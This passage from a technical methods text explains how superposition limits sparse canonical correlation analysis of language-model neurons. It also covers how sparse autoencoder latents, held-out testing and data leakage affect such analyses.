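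When the features have equal variance and their unit-length directions are evenly packed (meaning WW′ = (m/p)I), every feature has a squared ceiling of exactly p/m. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), presents the same limit as an error bound. If each feature has variance 1, the squared errors of any linear readout of all m features add up to at least m − p.

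A layer with ten times as many features as neurons has a typical ceiling of √0.1, or about 0.32. The number of prompts needed to find a support of a given size grows as 1/rho², so this layer needs about ten times as many as it would with a ceiling of 1. The expected squared ceiling is also p/m for a behaviour that combines many equally variable features in random proportions.

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, find the same decline when they compare two networks that represent the same features in independent random directions. The linear similarity between the networks' activations falls roughly in proportion to p/m, so networks with the same features can appear almost unrelated.

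A feature's share depends on how much it varies across the prompts. Suppose the 14,336 neurons of the running example store 143,360 features in evenly packed directions. Each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active on 0.07% of prompts, so about 100 are active at once. The ceiling for each is 0.32. If the researcher picks prompts so that feature j is active on half of them, while the others stay as rare as before, feature j's variance rises from 0.0007 to 0.25 and its ceiling to 0.99.

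A common behaviour can therefore have a high ceiling even in a layer with heavy superposition. In practice, prompts chosen to trigger one feature also trigger related ones, so the gain will usually be smaller. Changing the feature frequencies can also change the weights, which matters when a researcher reuses them on a second dataset.

### Three features in two neurons

The smallest case with more features than neurons that still fills a plane has three features of variance 1, no noise, and directions 120 degrees apart:

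w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (−1/2, 0.866), w_3 = (−1/2, −0.866)

Neuron 1 has variance 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.5, and neuron 2 has variance 0 + 3/4 + 3/4 = 1.5. Their covariance is 0 − 0.433 + 0.433 = 0. So Σ_x is 1.5 times the identity, u is proportional to w_j, and every feature has a ceiling of √(1/1.5) = √(2/3), or about 0.816.

| Behaviour follows | Neuron 1 alone | Neuron 2 alone | Both neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
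| Feature 1 | 0.816 | 0 | 0.816 |
| Feature 2 | −0.408 | 0.707 | 0.816 |
| Feature 3 | −0.408 | −0.707 | 0.816 |

A sparse analysis can keep a single neuron for feature 1 without lowering the correlation, but dropping neuron 1 for feature 2 lowers it from 0.816 to 0.707. The network represents both features equally well, and they differ only in their position relative to the neuron axes. Rotating all three directions by 15 degrees would give every feature two nonzero weights and leave every ceiling at 0.816.

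Removing feature 3 ends the superposition, since two features then share two neurons. The ceiling for feature 1 rises to 1, but its canonical vector becomes (1, 0.577), so its support grows from one neuron to two. Neuron 2 now acts as a suppressor, cancelling the part of feature 2 that appears in neuron 1. With all three features present, this would add as much interference from feature 3 as it removed from feature 2.

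Loss of sparsity and loss of correlation are therefore separate effects. The number of features that share the neurons limits the correlation. The number of nonzero weights depends on how the feature directions lie relative to the neuron axes and which other features the weights have to cancel. When the canonical vector is dense but the correlation is high, this suggests that the neuron axes are a poor coordinate system for the features. A low correlation may still be the best that any linear readout can achieve, even if the vector is sparse.

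### Which features get a neuron of their own

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues studied when training produces each of these codes. Their simplest network had to store two features in one dimension. It either dropped a feature or stored the two in exactly opposite directions (an antipodal pair), depending on how rare the features were and how much the second one mattered to the training loss. The change between these solutions was abrupt.

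*Toy Models of Superposition* studies neurons by adding a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, to the hidden layer, giving it a privileged basis. The networks have five neurons and are trained to reconstruct ten features, each 25% less important than the one before. For each level of feature rarity, the paper examines the network with the lowest loss out of 1,000 trained.

| How often each feature is active | What the five neurons represent |
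|---|---|
| 50% or more | Five features, with one neuron each |
| 20% to 50% | Three features with their own neurons, and three sharing two neurons |
| 15% | Two features with their own neurons, and five sharing three |
| 12% | One feature with its own neuron, and six sharing four |
| 5% to 8% | Eight features sharing all five neurons |
| 4% or less | All ten features, each on a different pair of neurons |

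Important and common features kept their own neurons longest. In the middle of the range, some features in a network could be read with a single weight, while others in the same network needed several. A sparse result for one behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the same layer will give a sparse result for another.

Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the task doesn't need the ReLU on the hidden layer, so these networks bypass it where possible, for example by shifting all their neurons into the positive range. The exact percentages therefore should not carry over to language models.

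Elhage and colleagues also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

D_i = ‖w_i‖² / Σ_k (ŵ_i·w_k)²

where ŵ_i is w_i scaled to length 1. If the features are uncorrelated with equal variance and there is no noise, D_i is exactly the squared correlation between feature i and a readout along its own direction, w_i′x. In networks without a privileged basis, the values clustered at 3/4 for features arranged as a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for an antipodal pair and 2/5 for a pentagon. Directions are evenly packed within each of these shapes, so the best linear readout does no better than w_i′x. The corresponding ceilings are 0.87, 0.82, 0.71 and 0.63.

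Superposition also appears at a larger scale. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the version without a privileged basis on 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average. The network always represented more features than it had dimensions. In narrow networks, some features had vectors close to zero, even though all 10,000 were equally common and equally important. Wider networks represented more features and, with enough width, all the features had vectors of similar length.

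The width at which this happened grew roughly in proportion to the number of active features. When some features were more common, they were represented first and took up more space. For CCA, the m in p/m should therefore count only the features that a layer represents. If a behaviour follows a feature that the layer doesn't represent, the ceiling on its correlation with the activations is zero, however many prompts the researcher collects.

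Which neurons represent a feature can depend on the network's random starting weights. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in those weights, with 64 features and 8, 16 or 32 ReLU neurons. They compared which features each neuron carried, using only the features that both networks in a pair represented. Almost every neuron had a correlation below 0.5 with its best match in the other network. A list of neurons from one network may therefore be useless for the other, even after renumbering the neurons to match as well as possible.

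### Neurons that get weight without carrying the feature

The last code in the table of toy networks puts each feature on only two neurons, yet the best linear readout uses all five. To see why, suppose that the ten features are equally common and equally strong on both of their neurons. Each neuron then carries four features, and any two neurons share one. The covariance matrix of the neurons has 4 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else. For the feature on neurons 1 and 2, the formula gives

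u ∝ (3, 3, −1, −1, −1)

Neurons 3, 4 and 5 don't encode this feature, but they act as suppressors for the other features on neurons 1 and 2. The ceiling on the correlation is 0.707, exactly as p/m predicts, compared with 0.632 for neurons 1 and 2 alone.

The support can grow much further, even without superposition. Suppose neuron 1 carries f_1 + f_2, neuron 2 carries f_2 + f_3, and so on, until the last neuron carries only f_p. Only neuron 1 carries f_1, but recovering f_1 exactly requires x_1 − x_2 + x_3 − …, which puts a weight of the same size on every neuron in the layer.

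A little noise shortens this list, because each extra neuron adds its own noise. With a noise variance of 0.01 and a long chain, the best weights shrink by about 10% from one neuron to the next, and 24 of them are at least a tenth as large as the first. The correlation is 0.95, compared with 0.71 for neuron 1 alone.

Neuroimaging researchers encountered this problem long before CCA was applied to language models. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which two recording channels are used to distinguish two conditions, such as imagined movements of the left and right hand. Channel 1 differs between the conditions and channel 2 doesn't, but their noise is correlated. The optimal weights give channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, which improves the correlation with the condition from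 0.83 to 0.92. These weights are right for prediction, but anyone who used them to locate the signal would pick the wrong channel.

Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to multiply the weights by the covariance of the data. In the linear model used here, this cancels the inverse:

Σ_x u ∝ Σ_x Σ_x⁻¹ w_j = w_j

They call the result the activation pattern. For the five-neuron code it is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), which identifies the two neurons that carry the feature. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) restates the general formula, which has a further factor for correlations among several estimated signals. That factor disappears in ordinary CCA because the canonical variables within a table are uncorrelated and have variance 1.

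With a single behavioural measure and unlimited data, the pattern is proportional to each neuron's own covariance with the behaviour. Penalised matrix decomposition sets the small covariances to zero. In this model it therefore selects neurons that carry the feature, while CCAR³ selects neurons that help to read it out. In the five-neuron code, penalised matrix decomposition should return two neurons and CCAR³ up to five, and both answers would be correct. A researcher who wants to predict the behaviour should use u, and one who wants to locate the feature should report the pattern as well.

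The pattern can be wrong in two ways. If the penalty has removed useful neurons, the fitted sum matches the feature less closely, and the pattern is less accurate too. In the triangle, keeping only neuron 2 for feature 2 gives a pattern of (0, 1), which misses neuron 1. If the feature is correlated with other features, the pattern also includes neurons that carry only those other features.

### When a nonlinear readout does better

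The linear ceiling limits weighted sums, but the information in the activations may be much better than that. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that carries f_1 − f_2, where each feature is independently 0 or 1. No linear readout explains more than half of the variance of f_1, however rare the features are. A ReLU applied to the neuron returns f_1 correctly unless both features are active at once. If π is the probability that a feature is active, this readout explains

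1 − π/(1 − π)

of the variance, which is 0.89 for features active 10% of the time and 0.99 for features active 1% of the time.

The triangle behaves similarly. If only feature 1 is active, with strength t, readouts along the three directions give t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so all three features are recovered exactly. If all three are active with equal strength, their directions add up to zero and the activations are the same as when none is active, so no readout can distinguish the two cases.

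Rarity doesn't help a linear readout because it reduces the signal as much as the interference. In the earlier example with 143,360 features, the readout along w_j is 1 plus interference when feature j is active, and interference alone when it isn't. The interference has a standard deviation of about 0.08, so a cutoff of 0.5 separates the two cases almost perfectly. But the feature is active on only 0.07% of prompts, and the small interference on the other 99.93% makes up most of the readout's variance, so the correlation is only 0.32.

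The later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so its behaviour can follow a feature closely even when the linear ceiling is low. A low rho therefore doesn't rule out that the network stores and uses the feature reliably. One quick check is to fit u as usual, choose a cutoff for u′x on the training rows, and see whether applying the cutoff raises the correlation on new prompts.

The code is still dense after a cutoff is applied, however. If the researcher keeps only 1% of the neurons in this example, the interference grows about tenfold relative to the signal, to a standard deviation of about 0.8. A cutoff of 0.5 would then give many false alarms. Methods that first recover the sparse features from all the neurons can do better, under conditions that compressed sensing theory describes.

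### What changes when features are correlated

The p/m average depends on the features being uncorrelated, and features in real text often occur together. If Σ_f is the full covariance matrix of the features, the formula for the canonical vector becomes

u ∝ (WΣ_fW′ + σ²I)⁻¹ WΣ_f e_j

where e_j is a column with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere.

The triangle shows how much this can matter. Suppose that feature 3 always equals the sum of features 1 and 2. Adding up the three directions gives

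x_1 = f_1/2 − f_2 and x_2 = −0.866 f_1

Now two neurons represent three features with a ceiling of 1 for each. Neuron 2 alone is enough to read feature 1, although w_1 lies entirely along neuron 1. The part of feature 1 on neuron 1 mixes with feature 2, while neuron 2 carries the difference between features 2 and 3, which equals feature 1 with its sign reversed. A sparse CCA would correctly select neuron 2, but this would not mean that w_1 points along neuron 2.

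Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that this holds generally. If the feature covariance has rank no greater than the number of neurons, a linear readout can recover every feature, even when there are more features than neurons. They call this linear superposition. They find that interference among correlated features can help the readout, whereas Elhage and colleagues treat interference as mostly harmful and something the network has to filter out.

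They tested this by listing which of 10,000 common words appeared in each Wikipedia passage and training networks to compress and reconstruct the lists. The directions for the months formed a circle, with "Christmas" near "December", so the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". Related words also clustered when the hidden layer was narrow. The clusters weakened as the layer widened, but returned when training penalised large weights, as language model training commonly does.

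Which of the two strategies a network uses depends on how many hidden dimensions it has. In a smaller experiment with 12 features whose correlations formed a circle, networks with fewer than six hidden dimensions reproduced the circle and relied on the correlations. Networks with six to ten dimensions arranged the features in antipodal pairs and used a ReLU to remove the interference. The covariance of real text is only approximately low-rank, so the same network can use both strategies.

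Correlated features can raise the ceiling for a behaviour table well above √(p/m), which makes prediction easier. They also make it harder to tell which feature the behaviour follows, because much of the weight can go to neurons that carry other features that usually occur with that feature.

### What the linear model leaves out

The equation x = Wf assumes that features add up. Klindt and colleagues tested this on a vision transformer. In one example, they compared its representation of an image containing both an elephant and a pink ball with the sum of its representations of each object alone. Across ten such examples, the representation of the combined image matched the sum significantly better than the representations of the separate objects matched each other. The images' raw pixels showed no such effect. The result is encouraging, but it concerns image representations rather than the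 MLP neurons of a language model.

Those neurons come after a nonlinearity, so they may split or combine the features they receive. Elhage and colleagues trained another network to compute absolute values. Without superposition, it uses one neuron for the positive side of a feature and another for the negative side. The difference between the two activations gives the feature, and their sum gives its absolute value. Two neurons are therefore enough to reach a correlation of 1 with a behaviour that follows either the feature or its absolute value, even though neither neuron is a linear function of the feature.

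Some properties need more than one direction. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent some quantities along curves and some concepts in several dimensions. If the days of the week lie on a circle, no single u can capture them, and a researcher would need at least two behavioural measures and two canonical pairs to recover the whole circle.

The behaviour may also combine features nonlinearly. Suppose a model refuses exactly when a request is both medical and urgent, and that half the prompts are medical and, independently, half are urgent. Even if each property has its own noiseless neuron, the best weighted sum of the two correlates with refusal at only 0.816. This is the same ceiling as in the triangle, but here there is no superposition. A ceiling below 1 is therefore not enough to diagnose superposition, and it helps to look at how the correlation rises as the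 analysis adds neurons.

With several behavioural measures, the opposite mistake is possible. Suppose that one neuron carries f_1 − f_2 and that the behaviour table has one column for each feature. CCA can set v = (1, −1), which reproduces the neuron exactly and gives a rho of 1. This perfect correlation comes from matching the network's mixture of the two features, and it doesn't mean that the neuron represents either one cleanly. Fitting each behavioural measure separately reveals the mixture, because each fit gives a rho of only 0.71.

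## Replacing neurons with sparse autoencoder latents

When superposition makes the canonical vector dense, researchers can encode the activations with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and run sparse CCA on its latents, hoping that each latent represents one feature.

### From activations to latents

The encoder of an SAE computes

z = σ(Ex + b)

where x is the activation vector at one token, E is a matrix with one row per latent, and b is a vector of offsets. The function σ sets most entries to zero. In a ReLU SAE it removes negative values, and in a TopK SAE it keeps only a fixed number of the largest entries. Training also requires a decoder, which turns z back into activations, but the CCA uses only z. The procedure has four steps:

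1. Find or train an SAE for the same model, layer and reading site, without using the behaviour scores.
2. Encode each token separately, and only then pool over tokens. The encoder is nonlinear and learned from single tokens, so encoding an averaged activation vector gives a different and less trustworthy result.
3. Drop latents that fire on too few prompts.
4. Run sparse CCA with the latents in place of the neurons.

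This also makes a sparse analysis of the residual stream reasonable, because the SAE supplies the special coordinates that the residual stream lacks.

Since σ is nonlinear, a weighted sum of latents can correlate more strongly with the behaviour than any weighted sum of neurons. It can also do worse, because an SAE reproduces the activations imperfectly and the latents lack whatever it misses. The trained SAEs tested in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) explained about 85% of the variance in activations from a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B. The other 15% may contain information about the behaviour. Fitting a dense probe to the original activations and comparing its held-out correlation with that of the latents gives a rough idea of the loss.

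### When the features are recoverable

Compressed sensing is the theory of recovering a sparse list of numbers from fewer measurements than the list has entries. Here the p neurons are the measurements and the m feature values are the list, with x = Wf as before. Liu and colleagues use two conditions from this theory. The first is that no more than k features are active at once, with k much smaller than m. The second, the restricted isometry property, is that W roughly preserves the distance between any two such sparse vectors f and g:

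(1 − δ)‖f − g‖² ≤ ‖W(f − g)‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖f − g‖²

The left-hand inequality ensures that different sparse vectors produce different activations, without which no method could tell them apart. Longon and colleagues require δ to be below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, which is sufficient but not necessary for exact recovery. For example, the three features 120 degrees apart have δ = 0.5 for k = 1, but a ReLU still recovers whichever one is active.

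Suitably scaled random directions satisfy the second condition with high probability when the number of neurons is of order

k ln(m/k)

In the earlier example, 14,336 neurons stored 143,360 features, with about 100 active at once. By the formula, recovering them takes about 730 neurons, far fewer than the number available. That number would reach 14,336 only if about 4,000 features were active at once, although the true limit may differ by a constant factor. So the features may be recoverable even though the linear ceiling in that example is 0.32.

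Recovering features is harder for an SAE than in compressed sensing, where W is known, because the SAE must learn the feature directions from the activations alone. Its encoder also makes a single pass, whereas the classical recovery methods solve an optimisation problem for each input.

Liu and colleagues estimated how much worse predictions get when an SAE has to learn the features from activations alone. They simulated networks with m = 1,024 features, of which k = 32 or 64 were active at once, and used one network's latents to predict the activations of a second network with the same features. When the SAE was trained with access to the true feature values, the predictions were almost perfect as long as there were at least k ln(m/k) neurons. Predictions from SAEs trained only on activations came fairly close, and were much better than predictions from the raw activations.

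Korznikov and colleagues set a harder test, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active at once. The formula gives about 102 dimensions for this case, so the test is at the edge of what the theory covers. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's decoder direction was above 0.8. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other popular types of SAE recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance.

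When some features were much more common than others, as they are in real text, all four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. A behaviour that depends on a rare feature may therefore have no matching latent, and a good reconstruction score would not show this.

### Similarity that superposition hides

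The best evidence that latents can reveal relations hidden in neurons comes from comparing networks with each other. Suppose two networks represent the same features in different directions, W_a and W_b. Representational similarity analysis measures how similar each network's activations are for every pair of inputs, then correlates the two sets of similarities. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, Liu and colleagues show that with many inputs the score approaches

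trace(G_a G_b) / √(trace(G_a²) · trace(G_b²)), where G = W′W

Each entry of G is the overlap between two feature directions, so the score depends on how each network arranges its features, not on the feature values. Linear centred kernel alignment, another common measure, has the same limit. For independent random directions, this limit is about p/(p + m), which gives the decline with p/m described earlier. With ten features per neuron, it is about 0.09.

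These scores can also rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. In another simulation, Liu and colleagues varied the share of features the two networks had in common, from 70% to 100%, and the number of neurons in the second network. Some pairs with partly different features scored higher than pairs with identical features, because the identical pairs represented their features in fewer neurons. Comparing layers by their rho with a behaviour probably carries the same risk. One layer may have a higher rho because it has less superposition, not because it represents the behaviour better.

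Longon and colleagues studied a stricter score that matches each neuron in one network with a neuron in the other and averages the correlations between the pairs. It equals 1 only if the two networks' neurons carry the same mixtures of features, ignoring the neurons' order and sign. If neurons in one network combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while neurons in the other combine 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, the best-matched neurons correlate at only 0.5. If both networks meet the compressed sensing conditions and an exact method recovers their features, the score on the recovered features is 1.

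Longon and colleagues tested this on the pairs of toy networks described earlier, training a TopK SAE with 64 latents, one per feature, for each network. With 16 or 32 neurons, the latents of the two networks matched much better than the neurons did, and with 32 the score approached 1. With eight neurons, the latents matched worse than the neurons did. An SAE can't recover a feature that its network has dropped, and they suspect the latents matched worse because the two smallest networks represented few of the same features.

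They then trained pairs of image classifiers, ResNet50s and vision transformers, from different random starting weights. Using latents instead of neurons improved the match at three of the four layers tested. Latents made the match worse at the intermediate ResNet50 layer, perhaps because that layer's features were already fairly separate and the SAE mainly added errors.

Their regression results are closer to a CCA with behaviour, because a regression can combine many columns. Latents from one network generally predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. But latents predicted latents less well than neurons predicted neurons, except in the toy networks with 32 neurons. Errors from the two SAEs may add up, and the extra columns may add noise. These problems are less of a concern with a behaviour table, because only the activations need encoding.

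Longon and colleagues also predicted brain scans of four people who had each viewed 10,000 images three times. For the first person, replacing neurons with latents improved the prediction of activity in high-level visual areas by 13.9% for ResNet50 and by 3.5% for the vision transformer. The other three people showed similar patterns. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs may have built useful new representations instead of undoing superposition.

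Liu and colleagues compared 630 pairs of layers from pretrained vision models in the DINO and CLIP families. In most cases, one layer's latents predicted the second layer's activations better than the first layer's raw activations did. This result is weaker than it looks, because they trained the SAEs on both layers together, and part of the training objective was to reconstruct each layer from the other's latents. Longon and colleagues trained their SAEs without using the brain data or the other network, so their comparison is cleaner.

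Neither paper tests behaviour. If superposition hides the relation between two networks with the same features, it seems likely to also hide the relation between a network and a behaviour that follows one of those features. This is an inference, and the real networks in both papers process images, not text.

### Latents against strong probes

Predicting labels from a language model's activations is a more direct test. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a tweet was happy. They read Gemma-2-9B's residual stream at the last token and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. To build each SAE probe, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression with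 an L1 penalty.

The baselines were logistic regression, principal component regression, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and a small neural network, all using the original activations. The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to this set of five methods would improve performance. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score and measured its performance on the test set. Choosing by validation score avoids reporting whichever of many SAEs happens to do best on the test data.

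With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also did not improve average performance when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced, and SAE probes did not beat logistic regression when some training labels were wrong. On eight datasets whose test prompts differed from the training prompts, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

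A probe using a single latent to detect the phrase "living room" scored an AUC of 0.99 on English prompts, where AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On French translations of the prompts, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent does not fire on the French phrase at all. A CCA on English prompts could give that latent a large weight, and the fit would not show that the relation depends on English.

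The choice of baseline also mattered. Taking each latent's maximum over all tokens, instead of reading only the last one, raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat the baseline from 2.2% to 19.6%. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave the baseline learned pooling over tokens too, the share fell to 8.7%. A fair test of whether latents predict a behaviour better than activations therefore needs the best possible pooling for both.

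These results are evidence against using latents to improve prediction, but they are less informative about sparsity, because the baselines could use every dimension of the residual stream while the SAE probes used at most 128 latents. A researcher who wants a short list might accept a small loss of accuracy. The relevant comparison is then with an equally short list of neurons, and latents aren't always better, since neuron circuits can be as small as latent circuits.

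Latents can also help find problems in the data. In a dataset of human and AI-generated text, one latent separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82 but fired mainly on punctuation. The AI-generated texts were more likely to end in a full stop. Kantamneni and colleagues could find the same flaw by running the ordinary logistic regression on other text and checking where it responded most, but an SAE makes this convenient.

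### Splitting, composition and absorption

Even when an SAE has captured a feature, it may not represent that feature with exactly one latent. Wider SAEs tend to split broad latents into narrower ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with an uppercase "L". Sparse CCA then needs two weights to capture a behaviour that depends on the letter regardless of case.

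Wider SAEs can also combine features, like the earlier code with one neuron for each pair of colour and shape. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give an example with three colours and three shapes in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Six separate latents could represent them with two active at a time, while nine combined latents need only one active. The penalty on active latents favours the nine, so a behaviour that follows "blue" needs weights on three latents instead of one.

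To look for such combinations in a real model, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE approximated each direction using about four of 2,304 more basic directions. For example, it decomposed the latent for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. It explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

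Small SAEs, by contrast, miss features. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller one. Adding latents like these to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstructions. They conclude that no single width gives a complete list of indivisible features. The support size in sparse CCA therefore depends partly on the SAE's width, so the analysis is worth repeating at two or three widths.

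Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in a Gemma-2-2B SAE that seemed to detect tokens starting with "S" but did not fire on "short". A separate latent for the word "short" fired instead, and its decoder direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. Removing the "short" latent's contribution greatly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter, but this effect disappeared when they first took the "starts with S" component out of that contribution. The model was therefore using the first-letter information, which the SAE had moved to the "short" latent.

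This again happens because SAE training favours few active latents. Every "short" starts with "S", so an SAE can use one fewer active latent by encoding both facts in the "short" latent and switching off the general "starts with S" latent. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy SAE where a general feature was active on 25% of inputs and a specific feature on 5%, always together with the general one. The general latent learned to fire only on the 20% of inputs where the general feature was active without the specific one.

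If a behaviour follows the general feature exactly, the general latent alone correlates with it at 0.87, and adding the specific latent raises the correlation to 1. With many specific features, the full canonical vector includes the general latent and many rare ones. A sparse analysis will usually keep only the general latent, so a monitor based on it would consistently miss the cases where a specific latent fires in its place. Chanin and colleagues found this absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

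### A different seed gives different latents

Retraining an SAE from different random starting weights can produce substantially different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired up the latents of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder both gave the same match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of latents were shared between SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for SAEs with about 32,000 latents trained on Pythia 160M. Unshared latents often had good explanations too, so a convincing description of a latent doesn't show that it would appear again if the SAE were retrained.

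Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in no more than 5%. These figures are more encouraging than the 30% for Llama, but the SAEs were smaller and the test required only the decoder directions to match. With more training, the unstable share fell to about 8% and levelled off.

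The unstable latents tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation, and removing them affected GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even after adjusting for how often each kind fired. They also lay in similar subspaces from run to run, which suggests that the SAEs often found the same region of activation space but divided it up differently. A synthetic test supported this explanation. When 20 of 100 true features lay in a shared plane, SAEs recovered the plane but not the individual features within it.

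Changing how SAEs are trained can make their latents more reproducible. In the GPT-2 experiments, SAEs trained with a penalty on the total size of the latents had almost no unstable latents, though they reconstructed the activations less accurately. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the instability to training the encoder and decoder independently, and reports that its alternative training method makes both ReLU and TopK SAEs more similar across seeds.

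A researcher can check how much the results depend on the SAE's training seed by repeating the CCA with an SAE trained from another seed. The two analyses can then be compared on their lists of selected latents and on their weighted sums, u′z, computed for the same new prompts. If the sums correlate strongly but the lists differ, the relation with behaviour is reproducible even though the individual latents are not.

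### Random dictionaries as a control

With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a behaviour by chance. To measure how much chance could explain, Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of an SAE at random values. In one version, the decoder directions stayed random while the encoder learned. In another, the encoder's weights stayed random, and training could adjust only the decoder and the thresholds at which latents fire. The second version is the better control for sparse CCA, because the encoder alone produces the columns of the table.

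The table below shows how accurately a probe on the best one or five latents identified concepts such as a text's sentiment or language. It covers one type of SAE, BatchTopK, on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Version of the SAE | Best latent | Best five latents |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Random decoder directions | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Random encoder weights | 0.64 | 0.73 |

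For the random decoder, the table gives the result from the better of two ways of drawing the directions. Korznikov and colleagues stress how well the frozen versions do and conclude that standard tests aren't enough to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. But fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons using the best single latent, even with only three training runs per version. In the table, their advantage over a random encoder grows from 0.08 with one latent to 0.12 with five.

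An accuracy of 0.65 from one latent is weak evidence that the latent represents the concept, since a random encoder does about as well. Rerunning the whole CCA with a random encoder of the same width and similar firing rates gives the corresponding baseline for a behaviour table.

Gerasimov and colleagues used a different control, training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The SAE latents could still score high on interpretability, but few reappeared across seeds. Reproducibility therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one, which automatic explanations did not.

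### What the wider table costs

Moving from 14,336 neurons to 131,072 latents makes the table about nine times as wide. The number of prompts needed rises only with the logarithm of the width. For the earlier example with a support of 20, the minimax formula gives about 860 prompts instead of 690. The number required by the condition for CoLaR rises from about 2,300 to 2,800.

A slightly smaller support makes up for this. Under the minimax formula, 15 latents need no more prompts than 20 neurons. If the relation involves 2,000 neurons but only 20 latents, the requirement falls from about 32,000 prompts to 860, and a higher rho would lower it further.

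These formulas assume that every column varies enough to be informative, and most latents rarely fire. One of the SAEs that Kantamneni and colleagues used has about 131,000 latents, with 114 active on an average token. The average latent therefore fires on

114 / 131,072 = 0.087%

of tokens. With 5,000 prompts read at the last token, it fires on about four of them.

Suppose that the model refuses 10% of the prompts and that every latent fires on exactly four prompts, independently of refusal. The probability that all four are refused is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, so about 13 of 131,072 latents will fire only on refused prompts by chance. Each of those 13 correlates with refusal at about 0.085, which is six times the usual standard error. That would normally rule out chance even with this many latents, but the standard error is misleading when a latent fires on only four prompts. In this data,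 the 13 latents would be indistinguishable from one that causes refusal whenever it fires.

With ten active prompts per latent instead of four, the expected number of perfect matches by chance drops to about 0.00001. A latent that fires at the average rate takes about 11,500 prompts to reach ten active ones, although latents that match the topic of the prompts will fire more often. Partial matches can still occur by chance, so ten is a bare minimum. Requiring a minimum number of active prompts also leaves fewer latents in the table, which reduces the logarithm again. But it also removes rare features, including some of the latents that absorption makes necessary.

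Pooling over tokens gives each latent more chances to fire. If firing were independent across tokens, the average latent would fire at least once in about 16% of 200-token prompts, or about 800 of the 5,000 prompts. Latents tend to fire repeatedly in the same text, so the true number will be lower.

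## Testing on held-out rows and on a second dataset

A sparse CCA returns a correlation and a list of neurons (or latents) even when the activations and behaviour are unrelated. To check that a result is more than noise, the researcher tests the fitted weights on rows not used in any part of the analysis. Those rows usually share the topics and style of the training rows, so the researcher needs a second dataset to check whether the relation holds for other kinds of prompts.

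### Keeping the test rows out of the analysis

Any step that uses the test rows can distort the held-out correlation. In the nested cross-validation described earlier, the researcher therefore has to make every choice, including which neurons to keep, on the training rows and apply it to the test rows without re-estimating anything. Both loops also have to keep each prompt family in a single fold. A family contains all the prompts written from one template, their paraphrases and every response sampled for them.

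Held-out correlations should keep their signs when averaged. A fitted canonical correlation is never negative, because the algorithm maximises it, but a held-out correlation can be. If the tables are unrelated, positive and negative values tend to cancel, whereas averaging absolute values would make chance correlations look like a weak relation.

Selecting columns on all the rows, including the held-out ones, can greatly inflate test performance. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) predicted three traits from brain connectivity, using the 5% of connections most relevant to each trait. When they selected the connections on the training rows only, their predictions of attention problems in one dataset correlated with the true scores at 0.01. When they selected them on all the rows, the correlation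 rose to 0.48. The correlation for age rose only from 0.80 to 0.83, so the inflation was largest for the trait they could predict least well. Ranking 14,336 neurons by their correlation with behaviour on all the prompts, even as a preliminary step, would be the same mistake.

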